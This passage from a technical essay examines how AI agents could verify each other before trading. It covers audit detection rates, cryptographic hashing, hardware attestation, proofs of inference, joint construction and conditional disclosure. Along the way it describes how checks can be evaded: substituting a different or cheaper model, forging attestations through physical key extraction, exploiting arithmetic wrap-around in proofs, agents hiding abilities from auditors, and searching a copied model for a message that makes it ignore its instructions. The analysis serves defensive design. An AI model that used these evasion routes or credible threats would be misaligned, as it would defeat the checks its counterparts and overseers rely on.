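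A should perhaps prefer a more capable inspector to a more similar one. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts about writers, such as their native language, from their texts. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the texts. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still with the texts alone. However, the experiment tested how well models read texts, not how well they predict an agent's choices.

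Shared weights help in building some tools, because the tool that describes activations starts from copies of the model under inspection. Agent A needs agent B's weights to use it, even if A runs on a different model. None of these experiments had one agent inspect another before deciding whether to trade with it, so they are only indirect evidence about deals.

### Measured rates and required rates

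Some of the measured rates would be good enough for a low-stakes deal. With a payoff of 5 for cheating, an inspection that catches 58% of cheats works if it flags no more than 16% of honest agents. One that catches 75%, as the human teams did, can flag up to half of honest agents and still work. Pooled AI agents that catch 42% would fail even if they flagged no honest agents. The investigators of concealed abilities did worst. If an inspection catches half of the cheats and flags every honest agent, the average payoff is 1 for honesty and 3 for cheating.

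Even the passing rates are hard to apply. The 58% is the rate at which at least one of ten guesses was right, whereas A has to make a single decision about whether to send the file. It is also an average over easy and hard models, and B's owner would pick a hard one. A could still combine methods that miss different things. In *AuditBench*, when a model agreed with users' mistakes, the agent identified it in 41 of 64 runs with summaries of automated test conversations, and in 17 with chat alone. When a model withheld information to protect animals, the agent identified it in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 with chat alone.

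High-stakes deals need far more evidence than any of these audits provides. The sabotage audit caught all three saboteurs, but an auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that an inspection catches at least 98% of cheats, researchers would have to test it on about 150 cheats and miss none. Those cheats would also have to be as well hidden as the ones B's owner could produce.

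A weak inspection can still be useful at high stakes if most agents are honest for other reasons. Suppose 97 of every 100 agents are honest, and A needs a chance above 98% that the agent it deals with is honest. An inspection that catches 58% of cheats and flags 10% of honest agents would pass about 87 honest agents and 1.3 cheats. About 98.6% of the agents that pass are then honest, just above what A needs. This works only as long as dishonest owners don't learn to beat the inspection.

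One audit of a popular model can serve everyone who deals with agents based on it, so a much more thorough audit would be affordable. But GPT-6.1 Astra's results show that a new version can be worse than the last, so each version needs its own audit. Agent A also has to know that agent B is running the version that passed, with instructions and tools that don't change how it behaves.

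## Knowing that the program shown is the one that runs

Jesse Clifton and co-authors suggested that advanced AI systems could make their commitments credible by letting counterparts inspect copies of them. A reader asked how anyone would know they had a true copy. One of the authors agreed that the question was important and knew of no paper on open-source games that really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other's actual code. The authors had assumed that very capable systems might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee. Such systems might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

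B's owner may want to switch programs for reasons unrelated to A's customer list, such as saving money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company could cut costs while still advertising the original model. It could run a smaller model, round the weights more coarsely, skip layers, drop part of the text or reuse an old answer. Customers can't detect this from the replies if it happens rarely enough. A could therefore have a thorough audit of a model that B uses only some of the time.

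### Identifying the file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. Changing one byte of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the model that passed, A and B can refer to exactly that model in one line. They also need hashes of the harness, the instructions and the tools.

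The theorems about FairBot assume that both owners submit their programs at the same moment, but B's owner could wait to see A's program before choosing one. Hashes can also prevent this. Each owner first publishes a single hash computed from its program and a long random number, then reveals the program and the number only once both hashes are public. The random number stops the other side from guessing likely programs and checking their hashes against the published one.

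For something as large as a model, the provider can build a Merkle tree. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that one of a million blocks belongs to the model, B sends the block and about 20 hashes, and A recalculates the root from them.

A still can't tell from this which program B is running, because B can send the right file with the right hash and then run a different program. A signature from B doesn't help either, because B can sign a false statement, so the signing key has to be somewhere B can't use it freely.

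### Attestation by hardware

Attestation puts the key inside a processor. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a protected program starts, the processor hashes the code it loads.
3. A sends a new random number, so that B can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the hash and the number.
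5. A checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

B could still answer A's questions from a machine that runs the program shown, and process the customer list on another. To prevent this, the protected program creates a new pair of keys when it starts, and the processor includes the public key in the signed statement. A encrypts the list with that key, so only the program that A has checked can read it. So for the file job, A doesn't need to know how many other machines B has.

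Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have supported attestation since the H100. Song points out that this ties A and B to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

A also has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels. Since 2025, researchers have published several physical attacks in which someone attaches inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory. Some recovered the keys that sign attestations, which B's owner could use to produce a valid attestation for a program that isn't running anywhere. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against people with physical access, which B's owner may have.

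A can reduce this risk by insisting on a machine in a data center that B's owner doesn't control, though A then has to trust the data center's operator. This is probably good enough when a stolen list is worth 5 to B, but it is less reassuring when the list is worth 101, because B's owner could offer the operator a share.

The signed hash describes the program only as it was at startup. If the harness downloads new code or instructions afterwards, the hash stays the same while B's behavior changes. The program that A approves therefore has to reject updates, or end the job before accepting one.

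### Proving what a model computed

A proof of inference removes the need to trust hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the provider can keep the weights secret.

It may seem surprising that A can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. Suppose a table has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B claims that multiplying it by (5, 6) gives (17, 39). A can check this as follows:

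1. In advance, A picks secret random numbers, say 2 and 7, and combines the rows: 2 × (1, 2) + 7 × (3, 4) = (23, 32).
2. A combines B's answer in the same way: 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 = 307.
3. A compares this with 23 × 5 + 32 × 6, which is also 307.

If B had claimed (18, 39), step 2 would have given 309. B could pass with a wrong answer only by luck, because it doesn't know A's random numbers. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the full calculation takes 25 million multiplications and the check takes 10,000.

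*Maverick* (2026) uses combined rows of this kind. The client computes them once and can then delete the weights, and the server only has to run the model. But the client needs the weights at the start, so the method doesn't work for a model that B's provider keeps secret.

Other systems let A check a result against a commitment to weights that it has never seen:

| System | Model | One proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
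|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 s | 0.2 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 401 billion weights | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 s | 19 MB | 21 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 93 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

The figures for zkLLM, the oldest of the three, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic has released its system, FlashProve, as open source, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The Llama 4 model it proves uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which makes the proof much easier than the model's total size suggests. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second when it proves 24 prompts together, or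 roughly nine seconds per prompt (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*).

Progress has been fast, but the overhead is still large. According to Song, FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what an efficient server needs to read the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so a job of a million tokens would cost about $16 and occupy one GPU for more than six hours. A might pay that for an important job.

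Length is a bigger obstacle. The longest text in Solberg's tests had 16,384 tokens. At that length, attention made up about half of the work, and the work it requires grows with the square of the length. At 20 tokens per customer, A's four thousand customers in Spain would take up 80,000 tokens.

### The model in the proof

Providers normally run models with rounded decimals, which cause the small differences between machines described earlier. FlashProve and Sable avoid these differences by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The most likely next token in Sable's version differs from the original model's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. The version's scores on two common benchmarks are at most 1.7 points lower than the original's.

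If an auditor tested the original model, A can't assume that the result applies to a version that often chooses different words. The auditor would have to test the version that B can prove things about, and B would have to use that version for the job.

Sable's arithmetic also wraps around at a prime number p of about 2.1 billion, much as a clock wraps around at 12. A total that is wrong by exactly p would look right, so a provider could change the calculation and still pass the check. Solberg prevents this by proving limits for every step that keep the numbers too small to wrap around.

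Proofs also differ in what they establish about the reply. By default, FlashProve proves only that one token is the model's top choice after a given text. It has an option for checking whole replies against a looser standard, but that option doesn't check random sampling and accepts a reply that B has cut short. Sable covers every token, the stopping rule and the random choices. The random numbers come from a seed that the provider doesn't choose. If B could choose the seed, it could try different ones until the model recommended what B's owner wanted.

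Sable isn't zero-knowledge, though. Each proof reveals a little about the committed weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of them. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound. They only tested the programs that implement the protocol, so here too the proof doesn't cover the code that runs.

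### Checking a sample

Song avoids the whole-number version by checking random parts of the calculation that the provider actually ran, with an allowance for rounding. If half of the parts are wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss them is 1 in 2^105, so even a provider that tried 2^64 times would almost certainly fail. Smaller faults require many more checks. If only a tenth of the parts are wrong, the provider needs 691 checks for the same confidence.

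With Song's default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and acknowledges that it may miss small changes to the text. A needs protection against small changes, because B's owner might alter only the name of the customer A should call first.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further in the same direction. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those along a few paths through the network. Proving and checking each take milliseconds, but one check can easily miss a fault, and the proof must include some of the weights. The method suits a client that makes many requests and can punish a provider after catching it once, but it suits A less well because a single leak is enough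 to do the damage.

### What a proof of inference can do for the file job

A proof of inference would help when A asks B which customers to call first. A and B could agree on an audited model, its instructions and a seed, and B could prove to A that this model produced the ranking from A's list. B's owner could then no longer move a customer down the ranking by hand, though the model itself might still give poor advice.

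The proof wouldn't help with deletion. As Song explains, it shows that the provider has a record of a correct calculation, but not which machine performed it. B could run the agreed model on the list, prove the result and still keep a copy of the list. B could also give the list to another model that the proof doesn't cover. Attestation has weaker foundations but is more useful here, because A can encrypt the list so that only one particular program can decrypt it.

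### Building the machine together

Tim Freeman proposed a way for B to prove its source code without asking A to trust any existing machine:

1. B publishes the program it wants A to believe it runs.
2. A and B together watch the construction of a new machine and see it load that program.
3. B hands everything it controls to the new machine and shuts down.

A never has to work out what the old B was. Dai calls this technology secure joint construction and uses it for the mergers described earlier.

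Dai also reduced the idea to a small game. A trusted service receives a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program. Each player may then hand control of its move in the prisoner's dilemma to one of these machines. Suppose A and B both submit "cooperate if everyone has handed over control to this machine, otherwise defect". If both hand over control, each gets 3. A player that submits another program or keeps control gets at most 1, so neither gains by deviating.

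Dai conjectured that merging and reading source code make the same agreements possible, and participants in the discussion proved a version of this for two players. Either method can support any average outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee by itself, which is a payoff of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The choice therefore depends on which method A and B can carry out in practice.

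Joint construction would be hard to carry out, and Dai acknowledged that the argument assumes the technology. A has to see that the transfer has happened and that B can't reverse it. Money is easy to transfer, but B may also have permissions and obligations that involve other parties and can't be divided or handed over gradually. The two may also be on different continents. Each needs instruments it trusts to inspect the new machine's parts, and someone could hide a circuit among the billions of components in a modern chip. If A bought its instruments from a company that B could influence, A still can't be sure that the program it was shown is the one that runs.

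Leskelä suggests that agents could jointly build an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than any of them, to judge whether their commitments are sincere. Each builder could watch the others, so none could easily bias the result. The arbitrator wouldn't have to punish anyone. But it might have to keep growing as the agents did, and it could use more resources than they gain from the extra trade it makes possible. It would probably also have to judge agents partly by their history and by small inconsistencies in their behavior.

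### Mutual checking between rival states

States that want an agreement on AI face a similar problem, because neither side will trust the other's computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing special verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center that all sides have verified. That center could run checks on confidential material without showing it to the other side. This applies Freeman's idea to a building, since the parties gain confidence by supervising its construction.

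Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-center computations today. They consider it feasible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, even if those governments want to keep military and intelligence uses secret. They are much more pessimistic about mobile devices such as weapons, which would be politically difficult to inspect closely.

States have some advantages over A. They can use satellites and intelligence services to look for undeclared data centers, and large collections of chips are hard to hide because they need buildings and electricity. A can't watch everything that B's owner does, and a copy of a customer list fits on a memory stick. States can also spend far more on verification than any single job is worth.

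A and B could still benefit from the same design. They would never build a data center for one customer list, but a neutral center that many companies trusted could host enforcement programs for all of their agents. The cost per deal might then be small.

### Copies and channels that nobody disclosed

Even if A solves all of these problems and knows exactly which program is running on one machine, B's owner may have other copies of B, perhaps with different instructions. In the discussion with Clifton and co-authors, one participant suggested that A might have to keep track of all of them, including offline copies set to start on a particular date.

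How much an undisclosed copy of B matters depends on what B promised. The copy can't read a list that A has encrypted for another machine. But if B promised not to contact A's customers for a year, any copy that knows who they are can break the promise, and so can an employee of B's owner. Joint construction has the same weakness, because A can watch B hand over ten accounts without knowing that B has an eleventh.

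A can't prove that no other copies exist by inspecting the ones it knows about. Harack and colleagues count negative claims like this one among the particular challenges of verification. A has two partial remedies. It can limit the promise to something that only one program can reach, as with the encrypted list. Or it can ask B's owner for a deposit that covers a breach by anyone acting for the owner, although this works only if A can detect the breach.

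A similar problem arises if B prepared a breach before the inspection, as in Leskelä's example of a server that copies files. Attestation describes a program and joint construction produces a clean machine, but A can't learn from either what is on the network outside. A would also have to control the connections, as the sandbox for the file job does.

### What an inspection gives away

B also takes risks when it lets A inspect it. If A receives B's weights, it has a copy of a model that may have been very expensive to train. B's notes may contain other clients' files. A could also run the copy thousands of times to search for a message that makes B hand over money or ignore its instructions, and then send that message to the real B.

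Even an honest A could use what it learns from B's code to bargain for a better price. Suppose the job is worth 100 euros to A, and B would do it for any price above 40. If only A can read the other's limit, it offers 41, and if only B can, it asks for 99. Each side therefore wants to see the other's program and hide its own, and both may refuse an inspection that would have made a deal possible.

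Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this problem when B has to prove only one exact fact. A sealed machine that runs both programs and reveals only their decision can also help, but decisions leak information too. If A can keep asking whether B would accept a given price, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find B's limit among a thousand possible prices, so the machine would have to restrict the number of offers.

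### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, ask what agents could achieve if they could reveal secrets only to programs committed to not misusing them. Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would find out where.

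For example, suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 has a 20% chance of winning if it is weak and an 80% chance if it is strong. War is then worth 0.1 to a weak country 2 and 0.7 to a strong one. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 0.7, country 2 will accept in either case, and country 1 will keep 0.3. If it offers 0.1, there will be war if country 2 is strong, but country 1 will still get 0.7 on average, so it offers 0.1.

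A strong country 2 could avoid the war by letting the inspectors in, but country 1 would then offer no more than 0.7, which is what war is worth to country 2. Country 1 could also attack the weak point. If that would leave country 2 with 0.2 less, country 2 does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

Now suppose country 2 can submit a program that reveals everything, but only to a program that is bound to offer an agreed split and leave the weak point alone. The payoffs below are for country 1 and then country 2:

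| | Country 2 is weak | Country 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7 (war) |
| Conditional disclosure | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Country 2 does better in both cases. Country 1 gives up a little if country 2 is weak but avoids the war if country 2 is strong, and country 1's average rises from 0.70 to about 0.72.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that programs with conditional disclosure can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it while withholding their private information from it. This includes every such outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. If a player submits a different program, the others share their private information with each other but not with that player, and punish it.

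The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- Players can withhold information but can't lie about it.
- Each program can make both its moves and its disclosures depend on the other programs.
- The players start with the same beliefs about what the others might know, and can use a shared source of random numbers.
- The programs that the players show each other are the ones that act.

The result depends heavily on the rule against lying. In earlier results without verifiable disclosure, the parties could reach only outcomes in which nobody would gain by misreporting. Here a weak country can't pass as a strong one, so the agreement doesn't have to give countries an incentive to be honest.

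DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that achieves these outcomes without requiring exact copies. It extends Oesterheld's program, which occasionally cooperates without looking and otherwise simulates its opponent. Here it occasionally reveals its information without looking too, which someone could exploit. If u is the largest payoff in the game and ε is the probability used for these unconditional steps, a player can gain at most

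> u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1)

by switching to another program. With u = 5 and ε = 0.01 this is about 0.1, but with u = 101 it is about 2, so high stakes call for a much smaller ε and a longer simulation.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents still have to show that the shared code governs what they do, and that sharing the code could reveal the secrets the program is supposed to protect. They suggest that each agent place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what their programs decide. If a copy tries to send out something the other side's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. A and B would need attestation or joint construction for the box. The copies would also need to understand each other, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that neural networks from different developers will do so unless those developers coordinate.

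### Threats

The same tools make threats more credible. Suppose B has obtained A's customer list and threatens to publish it unless A pays 4. Publishing it would cost A 10, but it would also cost B 1, perhaps in lost business. If A refuses, B has nothing to gain by publishing, so A can ignore the threat. But if B can prove that a program will publish the list automatically unless A pays, A does better by paying, and B gets 4 without carrying out the threat.

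A can protect itself by proving first that it will never pay. The payoffs, for A and then B, are:

| | B binds itself to publish | B makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself to refuse** | -10, -1 | 0, 0 |
| **A pays if threatened** | -4, 4 | 0, 0 |

If B knows that A has bound itself to refuse, the threat would only cost B money. The danger is that A and B each bind themselves before seeing the other's program. Leskelä mentions a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. This works only if the other driver has not already done the same.

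Credible commitments can also lock in very unequal deals. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers any outcome above the punishment level, including unfair ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, B could submit a program that cooperates 40% of the time if A always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If A accepts, A would get 1.2 on average and B would get 4.2. If A refuses, A would get at most 1. A could answer with a program that accepts only an equal split, but if B's program also accepts only its own terms, each gets 1.

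A neutral data center might refuse to run programs that carry out threats, but it would need a rule for recognizing them. "Pay me or I publish your list" is easy to classify as a threat, but "Lower your price or I will buy elsewhere" has the same form, and the center would have to allow it.
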